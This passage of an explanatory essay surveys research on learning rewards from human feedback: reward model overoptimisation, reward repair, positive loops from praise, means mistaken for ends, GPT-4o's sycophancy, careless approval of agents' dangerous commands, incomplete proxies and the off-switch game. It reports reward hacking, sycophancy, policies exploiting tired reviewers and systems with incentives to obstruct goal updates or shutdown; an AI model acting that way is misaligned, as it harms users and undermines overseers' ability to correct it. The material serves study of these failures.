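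A larger penalty doesn't help once the falls have left the record. Keeping every experience helps only for a while, because the falls become a tiny fraction of the total. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that it shouldn't.

The same thing happened to the Pong policy that Saunders and colleagues trained to avoid a forbidden move. They measured how often it still attempted the move with learning on or off, and with the policy either sampling actions by probability or always taking the most probable one.

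| How the policy chose its actions | Attempts per episode, learning on | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| According to their probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning cut attempts at the forbidden move to a quarter or to zero. While learning was on, the probability of that move varied between one in a billion and 0.3, even after the policy had mastered the game. Always taking the most probable action led to more attempts while learning was on, perhaps because once the forbidden move has become the policy's most probable action, the policy makes it every time. At least in a game that never changes, a policy is safer if its training stops when human supervision stops.

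If training has to continue, a permanent memory can help. Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability of a disaster within the next few steps. It learns from two collections, one of situations shortly before a disaster and one of safe situations, and draws half its examples from each. However rare disasters become, they still make up half of what it studies. The training process then subtracts

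λ × F(s′)

from the value of an action, where F(s′) is the estimated probability of disaster in the situation the action leads to, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With the fear model, every policy in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a moving cart, a fear model with a range of only five steps sometimes warned too late to save the pole, so the researchers extended the range to 20. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Seaquest, the policy scored more points but lost lives about as often as before, possibly because it was trading lives for points.

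No person gave feedback in any of Lipton and colleagues' experiments, so forgetting is a weak argument for keeping people involved. The fear model needs a way to recognise a disaster after it has happened. In a game, the player loses a life, and a car could use a crash sensor. An assistant that gives a customer bad advice has no such signal, so a person may have to report the harm before the system can store it in memory.

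### How long old judgements last

Developers also train language models against reward models, and they need to know how much training a fixed set of judgements can support. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a stand-in for people, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They optimised answers against a frozen proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

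They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))].

Here π₀ is the original policy, π is the new one, and the average is over the new policy's answers. If the new policy makes each of its answers 20 times as probable as the original did, the divergence is log 20, or about 3. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true score R follows

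R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For reinforcement learning they found

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d).

In both formulas, α describes the early improvement and β how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula, the true score rises to a peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5, then falls, returning to its starting value at d = 5. To test the formula for best-of-n sampling, the researchers fitted it to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

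A frozen reward model is therefore useful at first, but training against it for too long does harm. More comparisons raised the true score and reduced the later decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Only new judgements extended the useful period. Four times as many comparisons raised the true score substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change it.

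A common safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It slowed the policy's movement but did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting point. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The fall in the true score also reveals something about the proxies' errors. Suppose a proxy's score is the true score plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed. When optimisation raises the proxy score, the expected true gain is

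proxy gain × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The true score lags behind the proxy but never falls. Since it did fall, noise of this simple kind cannot be the whole explanation. The proxies probably had systematic errors on unfamiliar answers, like the email assistant's reward model with its taste for length.

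Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the answers, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. This suggests that the problem comes from the fixed set of judgements, whether or not a separate reward model is trained on them.

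Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible improvement depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, it can never exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread in quality among possible answers, and p the share of those answers relevant to a given question. More training can still help until K exceeds the logarithm. After that, the comparisons can't guide further improvement, and more training only risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

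Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons raise the ceiling slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues tested the general shape of the law with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and it accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in their results.

The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs for comparison has no information about which answers are good. Online feedback breaks this assumption by design, since after the first round people compare answers from a policy that has already improved. The ceiling therefore applies to judgements collected in advance. Each online judgement may be worth more, but we can't use the formula to calculate how much more.

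### Repairing a faulty reward

If a reward has only a few errors, it may be cheaper to fix them than to collect judgements forever. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward that a person has written by hand and learn a correction to add to it:

1. A policy trains on the current version of the reward.
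2. A judge compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers.
3. A network learns a correction that makes the reward agree with the judge's choices, and the process starts again.

The correction stays close to zero where the original reward already ranked a pair of behaviours correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, the method tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour, on the theory that reward hacking usually comes from rewards that are too high.

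The researchers tried this on four simulated tasks whose rewards had known faults. In one, the reward for a fleet of self-driving cars was the average speed of traffic, and the cars learned to block a motorway's slip road so that nobody else could join. In another, the reward for an insulin controller put too much weight on the cost of treatment, and the controller sacrificed the patient's health to save money. With simulated judges and three runs per task, the repaired rewards did at least as well as every alternative given the same number of comparisons.

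Several of the alternatives also received online feedback, collecting comparisons throughout training, but some were unstable. Their performance fluctuated or declined as more comparisons came in, because a small change in the reward can change the policy a great deal. Users would have needed to know the true score to choose a good time to stop. Online feedback is evidently not enough by itself, and it also matters which behaviour the judge compares and how the correction uses the answers.

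A repair may not last, either. When the researchers froze the repaired rewards and trained for longer, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic lockdown tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues found the same problem in language models in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026). They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to patients as a counsellor and, separately, to write short stories. The reward models were trained on clinical psychologists' judgements for the first task and people's preferences among stories for the second, then frozen. In both tasks the reward kept rising over 200 training steps, while scores on an outside benchmark improved at first and then declined.

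The policies had become repetitive. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. One "Okay" is harmless, which may be why a reward model that scores a single reply at a time does not penalise it. But the decline still occurred when the policy held conversations of several turns, which gave the reward model access to its earlier replies.

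Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model. They used a list of 20 undesirable patterns from an earlier run, with examples of each, to build about 15,000 new pairs of replies. In each pair, the preferred reply showed none of the patterns and the other showed at least one. They added the pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell as the reward climbed, and most of the policy's faults were new.

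An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted this. The old reward model matched 78.5% of the test judgements and the new one matched 78.6%, presumably because the test replies were nothing like those a policy produces after long training.

Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model only once and then froze it again, so the failed repair is not evidence against online feedback. Software, rather than a person, chose the preferred reply in each new pair, and it chose only replies that the old reward model had rated in its top quarter, so the old model's other errors could easily have carried over. Psychologists comparing the same replies might have corrected more errors. Still, the result fits the insulin task and the four-step mechanism, in that training shifts to unknown errors when a repair removes the known ones.

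Continual correction worked better. Baldo and colleagues propose a method called Dynalize, in which a language model reads 32 recent answers every five training steps and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. Each time, it can add one new penalty to a list. A second language model checks every answer against the current list and subtracts half a point for each match.

| Task and benchmark | Frozen reward model alone: best, then final | With evolving penalties: best, then final |
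|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69, then 3.37 | 3.92, then 3.80 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench Creative Writing) | 58.9, then 54.8 | 62.1, then 60.5 |

With penalties, the scores still fell from their peaks, but much less. The method can only react to habits that have already appeared, so "okay" spread just as fast as before until a penalty was added for it. The counselling results are also somewhat circular, because the language model that wrote the penalties also graded the replies. But a different model, Kimi-K3, also scored the policy with penalties higher, at 4.06 to 3.54 at the end of training.

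These results support the idea that someone or something has to keep examining the policy's current behavior, but they do not show that a person has to do it, because software generated all the penalties.

### Do people have to stay?

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) report policies that kept improving after human feedback stopped. Their data came from 50 people who watched a policy learn three visual games and continuously rated its behaviour from −1 to 1. Each person gave five minutes of feedback on a bowling game and ten minutes each on a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. A reward model then supplied the feedback, and training continued for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other two.

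People seemed to praise a policy for exploring at first and to expect more of it later, so nearly identical behaviour could receive very different ratings. Ji and Chen therefore compared only ratings from the same five-second window, assuming that a person's standards hardly change in that time. Each window contains ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. A pair counted as a tie if its ratings differed by less than 5% of the scale.

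In a second version, the reward models of all 50 people voted on each pair, and the share of votes became the label. Policies trained this way did better than those trained on an earlier method's reward models. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, they also beat policies trained on expert-designed rewards. The version without voting was less reliable. When it used feedback from all 50 people instead of only the 15 with the best cognitive test scores, it did slightly worse than the earlier method in the treasure hunt.

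So continued human feedback is not always necessary, and ten minutes of feedback can support at least another 50 minutes of training. Voting probably helps because a policy gains less from exploiting one person's odd preferences if 49 other reward models don't reflect them. Each policy also continued from where the human phase had ended, whereas Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models were used to train a policy from scratch. The games also provided occasional rewards, so the policies had not learned from human feedback alone.

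Differences in training time may explain the apparent conflict with the Atari results. Gao and colleagues' curves rise and then fall, and the benchmark scores of the counselling and story-writing policies did the same. Ji and Chen's fifty minutes of training may have been too short to reach the peak, and their results don't show what would have happened with longer training.

A developer could accept that limit and stop training near the peak, but would need to know where the peak is. Ji and Chen could track their policies' progress using the game scores. The company with the email assistant has only the reward model's score, which keeps rising after the answers start to get worse. Someone would have to read the new answers to find out when to stop.

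## When human feedback itself causes repetitive or harmful behaviour

Having people review a policy's new answers helps only if they judge them well. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as more judgements come in, but if most people make the same mistake, further feedback reinforces it.

### Praise that makes finishing unprofitable

People who train a system with praise and criticism mostly praise it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone reviewed feedback from 46 people who had used TAMER to teach a program to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more praise than criticism, and one gave equal amounts of each. Eight of the 27 Tetris trainers had programs that could not clear ten lines in a game, and even they mostly gave praise.

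This does little harm in TAMER, which optimises only for the next piece of praise, but it causes problems when an algorithm adds up future rewards. Suppose a trainer teaches a robot to walk to a door, giving one point for each step towards it and nothing for each step back. The robot can earn a point every two steps indefinitely by stepping forward and back, whereas it stops earning points if it reaches the door, because the session ends. Knox and Stone call this the problem of *positive circuits*.

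The value of such a loop depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards:

total = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

| γ | Walking straight to a door 19 steps away | Stepping forward and back for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 17 | 50 |
| 1 | 19 | Infinite |

With γ at 0, the robot always takes the step that earns praise now, so it walks to the door. With γ at 0.99, it would finish only if the trainer added a bonus of nearly 50 points for reaching the door. With γ at 1, no bonus would be large enough.

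Knox and Stone tested this with reward models from 19 people who had trained the simulated car. They used a standard algorithm to train a new policy on each model. With γ at 1, all 19 policies ended up with the worst possible result, never reaching the top of the hill in the 400 steps allowed. They had driven well at first and then got worse, and the five that the researchers watched were each repeating a loop. With γ at 0.99, 18 of the 19 policies also ended up with the worst possible result.

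Those reward models were fixed, so nobody could punish the car for looping. In a second experiment, 42 online workers trained a robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, and could praise or punish whatever it did. Some trainers adapted, and most of those with the discount factor γ set to 0.99 or 1 punished more than they praised. One trainer with γ at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had worked. Even so, success rates fell steadily as γ rose. By the end, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop that gave a net positive reward, including half of the models from trainers who had mostly punished. To prevent this, a trainer would have to balance praise and punishment around every possible loop, including loops the robot has not yet tried.

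Setting γ to 0 avoids the problem, but the robot then learns only which step to take in each place, not where it is going. Knox and Stone tried another remedy in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start and could earn more praise, so finishing no longer meant losing future praise. Success rates were then similar for every γ below 1. The researchers also blocked the usual path after training. Of the 19 robots that had learned the task with γ at 0.99, nine found another way to the water, while none trained with γ below 0.9 did.

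The remedy worked in a maze of 30 squares, where the algorithm could keep re-evaluating every square. Larger tasks require an algorithm that concentrates on nearby squares, and when Knox and Stone switched to one, the bias towards praise caused problems again.

### Rewarding promising steps

People also reward behaviour that looks like progress. Ibarz and colleagues repeated some of their Atari experiments with human contractors instead of the program that usually judged the 1.7-second clips. The researchers told the contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors still preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in particular directions.

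This might have helped in games where points are rare, but it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the policies in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. For example, if a reward model rewards heading towards an exit, a policy can collect that reward repeatedly without leaving.

Policies trained on human judgements did clearly worse than those trained on the program's judgements in three of the nine games, and better in only one. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile because it gave an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive. Labelling mistakes may also have contributed in that game. The contractors mislabelled 5 to 10% of pairs, but errors at that rate did little harm in most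 of the other games.

The contractors kept labelling new clips throughout training. This online feedback had closed other loopholes, but it did not stop the policies from repeating themselves, perhaps because each new move towards the exit looked promising and the contractors rated it highly. They could not tell from a 1.7-second clip that the player had been doing the same thing for an hour. Longer clips, or a count of how often the player had been in the same place, would give them a better chance of noticing.

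### Confusing means with ends

A reward for progress can do damage far out of proportion to its size. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) opens with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant can't tell whether she enjoys vegetables or eats them for her health. If she enjoys them, it should cook them more often, but if she only wants to be healthy, she might prefer a healthier ice cream.

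The paper's main example has three states and is easiest to follow alongside another of its cases, an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

- **Waiting:** the therapist has no patient, and the reward is 0. At each step there is a 1% chance that one arrives, so the wait lasts 100 steps on average.
- **The means:** the patient does an exercise, resisting a compulsion for one minute. This is unpleasant, so the reward is −1. The therapist can repeat the exercise or move on.
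- **The end:** the patient recovers, and the reward is 20. The therapist then goes back to waiting.

A full cycle takes 100 + 1 + 1 = 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose people approve of the exercise because it leads to recovery, so the reward model scores it at 1 instead of −1.

| What the therapist does | True reward per step | Reward model's score per step |
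|---|---|---|
| Moves on to recovery each time | 19/102 = 0.19 | 21/102 = 0.21 |
| Repeats the exercise for ever | −1 | 1 |

A policy trained on these scores repeats the exercise for ever, which is the worst thing it could do.

A smaller error can also trap the policy. If the reward model scores the exercise at x, repeating it yields more reward than moving on when x > (20 + x)/102, which means any x above about 0.2, or a hundredth of the score for recovery. The threshold is this low because the wait for a new patient is so long. If a new patient arrived after ten steps on average, x would have to exceed 1.8, and a score of 1 would be harmless. The danger is therefore greatest when the policy can reach the end only rarely but can repeat the means without limit.

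Comparisons can produce exactly this error. Marklund and colleagues assume that people choose between clips by adding up two things:

rewards during the clip + V(final state),

where V is the total reward they expect from that point on, measured relative to the long-run average. The standard method assumes that people consider only the first part. If people in fact compare single steps from the same starting point in this way, the reward model learns V in place of the reward, however many comparisons they make. In the example, it would score the exercise 18.6 points above waiting, and recovery 19.8 points above waiting. Longer clips reduce the confusion because they show more of the actual rewards, but a little confusion may be all it takes.

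The proof covers only this small example and assumes that people predict the future perfectly. However, Marklund and colleagues also point to a policy in Montezuma's Revenge that climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. It could finish the level only once, but could collect reward from the reward model for the top rung indefinitely. This case probably comes from Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models, which had learned from a program's labels. If so, a reward model can reward a means as if it were an end even when the source of its labels does not make that mistake.

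Rewards that programmers write by hand can have the same fault. Marklund and colleagues recall a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned rewards for getting closer to its goal and learned to circle it without ever arriving. A programmer can prevent this by subtracting as much reward for moving away as the bicycle earns for moving closer, so that every loop earns a total of zero. Human trainers have difficulty tracking these totals in their heads.

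The paper also describes a thought experiment in which people want a system to shut down and reward its steps towards doing so. A policy might then earn more by staying on and repeating those steps, following the same logic as the endless exercise.

A company would presumably notice that its therapist never cured anyone and fix that fault. Marklund and colleagues expect that the policy might then settle on another intermediate step, which would need its own fix. The attempt to repair the counselling reward model failed similarly, with new faults replacing most of the old ones.

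### Rewarding what pleases

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

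In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its own reliance on short-term feedback for the model's sycophancy. The company trains its models partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which users can give within seconds of reading an answer. A user who asks whether to leave a steady job and open a café may rate encouragement above a question about the rent, because encouragement is more pleasant and the user may not find out for a year whether the advice was good.

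The ratings also weakened the influence of OpenAI's other reward models, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Before the release, some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but users in a trial liked it, so the company released it. Users' immediate reactions therefore misled OpenAI twice, first in training and then in testing. More ratings of the same kind would not have helped. The warnings came from testers' impressions of the model as a whole, and later from users' complaints.

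Users' preference for agreeable answers is not limited to one update. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models endorsed users' views and actions more often than human judges did, and users preferred and trusted those models more. They also cite a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which users favourably rated exchanges that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality.

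A rewarded habit can also spread to conversations where nobody asked for it. OpenAI traced one such case in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The reward used to train this personality favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

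OpenAI does not say that human ratings produced this reward, so the goblins are not evidence of what users like. They do show how a small preference in a reward can grow:

1. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the playful answers mentioned goblins.
2. The model mentioned goblins more often, including when users had not chosen the Nerdy personality.
3. OpenAI used some of the model's answers as examples in later training, which reinforced the habit.

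OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also had to instruct the model to avoid mentioning them in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

People had noticed the goblins months earlier, but a single goblin seemed harmless, even charming. Someone rating one answer at a time would have had little reason to mark it down, as with the counselling model's "Okay".

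### Careless approvals as training data

Users of AI agents also give feedback when they approve or refuse an action, sometimes with very little thought. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if training counts approvals as successes, a policy can learn to earn reward by exploiting the human reviewer. A tired reviewer might accept any well-written explanation of a plan that an alert one might question and not approve. Training would then favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer even less attentive.

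In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests how weak the training signal from human feedback could become. If each approval counts as +1 and each refusal as −1, a harmless request that 97% of users approve scores 0.94 on average. A dangerous request refused at the testers' rate scores about 0.73. Training would have to rely on that difference of about 0.21 to tell the two apart.

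| Reviewers | Dangerous requests refused | Average reward for a dangerous request | Gap to a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly attentive | 100% | −1 | 1.94 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Anthropic's testers late in a session | 5% | 0.90 | 0.04 |

With the tired testers, the penalty for danger almost disappears. If the dangerous command also finished the job a little faster and training rewarded speed, the policy could easily learn to choose it. A rule like COACH's makes an action more probable whenever the feedback is positive, so the testers' approvals would directly reinforce the dangerous command.

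This calculation is hypothetical. Anthropic's testers were not training a model, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a possibility, without measuring it. Still, each part of the loop is plausible, since people do approve things carelessly and training does make approved behaviour more common.

### Improving the feedback

**Asking people to compare clips instead of scoring them** removes part of the bias towards praise, because someone who likes everything still has to say which of two clips is better. But comparisons don't determine whether finishing a task should earn more reward than continuing. Adding one point of reward to every step leaves comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but it adds more to the total reward for a long game than for a short one.

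The developers have to decide that themselves. Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games from the policy so that play seemed to continue forever, as in Knox and Stone's maze, where they sent the robot back to the start. This caused a problem in Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air. The policy never learned to surface, because the extra shooting time it gained was worth more than the small penalty for losing the game.

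*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) made every reward negative in a landing task, which encouraged the policy to finish. This is sensible if the task usually ends in success. In a driving task, however, a policy that loses points at every step could lose fewer by crashing early. Knox and Stone similarly rejected all-negative rewards because they prevented trainers from telling the system which endings were good.

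Comparisons don't prevent the other faults either. Marklund and colleagues showed that the confusion of means and ends can arise from comparisons, and someone who enjoys flattery will choose the more flattering of two answers.

**Better models of human judgement** could let an algorithm correct a bias in feedback instead of learning it. Most methods assume that people's judgements are right on average, with some random error. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that feedback also depends on who gives it and in what setting, and that it changes as people learn or lose motivation. An algorithm that accounts for people judging a clip partly by what they expect to happen next can try to separate that expectation from the reward.

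Another option is to treat feedback as the advantage, as COACH does, but measured against the best possible policy instead of the current one. Marklund and colleagues cite work showing that training on exact advantages of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged. No action can be better than the best one, so these advantages are never above zero, and neither is their total around any loop. But the same work found that policies did poorly in tests when the reward model had learned the advantages only approximately. A small error can push a loop's total above zero and recreate the positive circuit.

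Lindner and El-Assady report that attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results. They also expect more realistic models to make training harder. This approach seems most promising when researchers already know the direction of a bias, as they do with praise.

Trained raters should make fewer careless mistakes, but instructions alone are a weak remedy. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors rewarded exploration despite instructions to judge only outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching reviewers what kinds of error to expect, giving them breaks and planting known errors to see whether they notice. They also want developers to check approvals against an independent measure of oversight before relying on them. For example, if a reviewer misses a planted error, a company could leave all of that session's approvals out of its training data.

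That would remove much of the careless feedback. It would do less about sycophancy, because a rater can catch every planted error and still prefer the friendlier of two answers.

**Rewarding long-term outcomes** avoids several of these problems, because people judge the result itself instead of guessing what a step will lead to. If the AI therapist earned a reward only when a patient was still well six months later, repeating the exercise would earn nothing. But such feedback is slow and scarce. Developers reward intermediate steps because a policy learns much faster that way, so they would probably have to combine both kinds of reward and check that the short-term rewards still predict the outcome.

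After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is better than relying on ratings made within seconds, but satisfaction is still an opinion, and a user whom a chatbot has flattered for a year may be very satisfied with it. In the case of the user who asked about opening a café, checking whether the café made money would be more informative.

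## The conditions under which people must keep giving feedback

Any reward that a developer can measure omits something that people value. For example, a café's takings over a year are a better test of the advice its owner received than a thumbs-up, but they don't show whether the owner is happier. Several mathematical results describe when pursuing a fixed goal must lead to a bad outcome, how often people have to correct the goal, and when a system benefits from letting them do so. These results concern simplified models, so whether they apply to a real system depends on their assumptions.

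### How an incomplete goal ends badly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that a person values. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a system a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the system changes the world step by step to maximize the proxy.

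Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Total utility is the sum of the four values. Suppose none of them can fall below zero, and the service starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement.

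| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce. Total utility peaks in the middle row, but the proxy keeps rising. In the last step, diversity and well-being together lose their remaining two points, while revenue and engagement gain 0.14. The service then stays in the last row because its proxy can't go any higher. Gao and colleagues' frozen reward models produced the same rise and fall in the true score.

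The floor of zero limits the damage in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that with other attributes and limits, the final utility can fall below any level one cares to name. It does so for every incomplete proxy if

- pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad (formally, for every u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set), and
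- at least one attribute outside the proxy can fall low enough.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among all states with a utility of at least u. The system can still raise the proxy from there by shifting a little more from an attribute the proxy omits to one it includes. The proxy's maximum must therefore lie at a utility below u, and a system that never stops optimising ends up there.

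The compactness condition holds when each additional unit of shortage does more harm than the last. Suppose two attributes must add up to zero, and an amount s of either is worth 1 − e^(−s). If optimizing an incomplete proxy raises the first attribute from 0 to 5, the second falls to −5, and total utility drops from 0 to about −146. If every unit were worth the same, the loss in the second attribute would cancel the gain in the first, and the incomplete proxy would do no harm.

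The theorem describes what eventually happens if optimisation never stops, but not how soon it happens. People might therefore be able to get the benefit and stop in time, if they knew when to stop.

Designers might hope to avoid the problem by describing what they want in enough detail at the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much detail they would need for a very capable agent whose fixed goal depends only on outcomes:

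bits of information ≥ (1/p) × D.

p is the chance that such an agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the easiest outcome and averaging over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If a score below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe and pursuing an arbitrary goal would score about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designers must then supply at least four million bits. Each answer to a comparison carries at most one bit, so they would need at least four million comparisons.

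These inputs are invented, and the proof treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others, so learning that one blackout is bad gives the agent no information about the next. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive. Whether it would be depends on how well the agent generalises, which their model treats only in an extreme form. They also prove that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can improve on the starting point with very little information, because in their model only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe. They suggest that continually updating the goal might help with capable agents, but leave open when it would work.

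### Updating the goal at intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which updating does work. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and gives the system a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the system off. The proxy still can't include everything, so it should contain whatever is most worth having more of at the moment. They measure this by an attribute's *sensitivity*, the utility it adds per unit of resources it uses:

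sensitivity = (∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s),

where U is utility, C is resource use and s is the amount of the attribute. In the recommendation example, one more unit always adds one point of utility, but its resource cost grows with s, which gives a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is the right one. When all four values reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, no exchange can improve the total, and the person should stop the service.

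Suppose revenue and engagement each rise by one point a week. A person who checks weekly stops the service after four weeks, when the total is 20. A person who checks every three weeks finds a total of 19.7 at the first check. Revenue and engagement are still the scarcer pair, so this person lets the service continue, and by the second check the total has fallen back to 16. If the service worked ten times as fast, it would reach the bottom row of the table in under five days, before even the first weekly check.

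The system therefore has to change the world slowly relative to the rate of updates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, unless the sensitivities are tied, there is a region around any starting state within which raising a well-chosen proxy also raises utility. For small changes, the gain is proportional to the size of the change, while the error from treating sensitivities as constant is proportional to its square, so the gain exceeds the error when the change is small enough. The system's speed multiplied by the time between updates must be small enough to keep it inside that region.

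The system must also waste nothing, taking from omitted attributes only what it needs to improve the proxy. A wasteful service might wipe out the diversity of its content for a few pence of revenue, and its proxy score would still rise. Such a system can do any amount of damage in any interval, however short, so the best outcome a person can guarantee is no gain, by switching it off at once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people judge the sensitivities correctly, and leave human error to future work. In the example, a person who mistook diversity and well-being for the scarce pair would make things worse immediately, and the total would fall from 16 to 14.1. Tiredness acts more like a longer interval between checks. Someone who notices a necessary change at only one check in four needs four checks on average to catch it, so their weekly checks protect little better than monthly ones.

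Finally, the system must not obstruct the updates. The proof assumes it won't, but a system that pursues its current proxy will usually score worse on that proxy once someone changes it or switches the system off.

### When an agent gains by deferring

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse an agent that is supposed to give a person what they want but is uncertain what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. The action is worth U to the person, possibly less than zero, and switching off is worth 0. If h(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the gain from asking is

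Δ = E[h(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Suppose the invoice agent estimates that a payment has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being a fraud that costs 50. Paying at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. A person who always judges correctly would allow the good payment and stop the fraud, so asking is worth 9 on average, a gain of 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

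The argument for asking a person fails if the agent is certain and the person is fallible. An agent that is sure a payment is good gains nothing by asking and risks a mistaken refusal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

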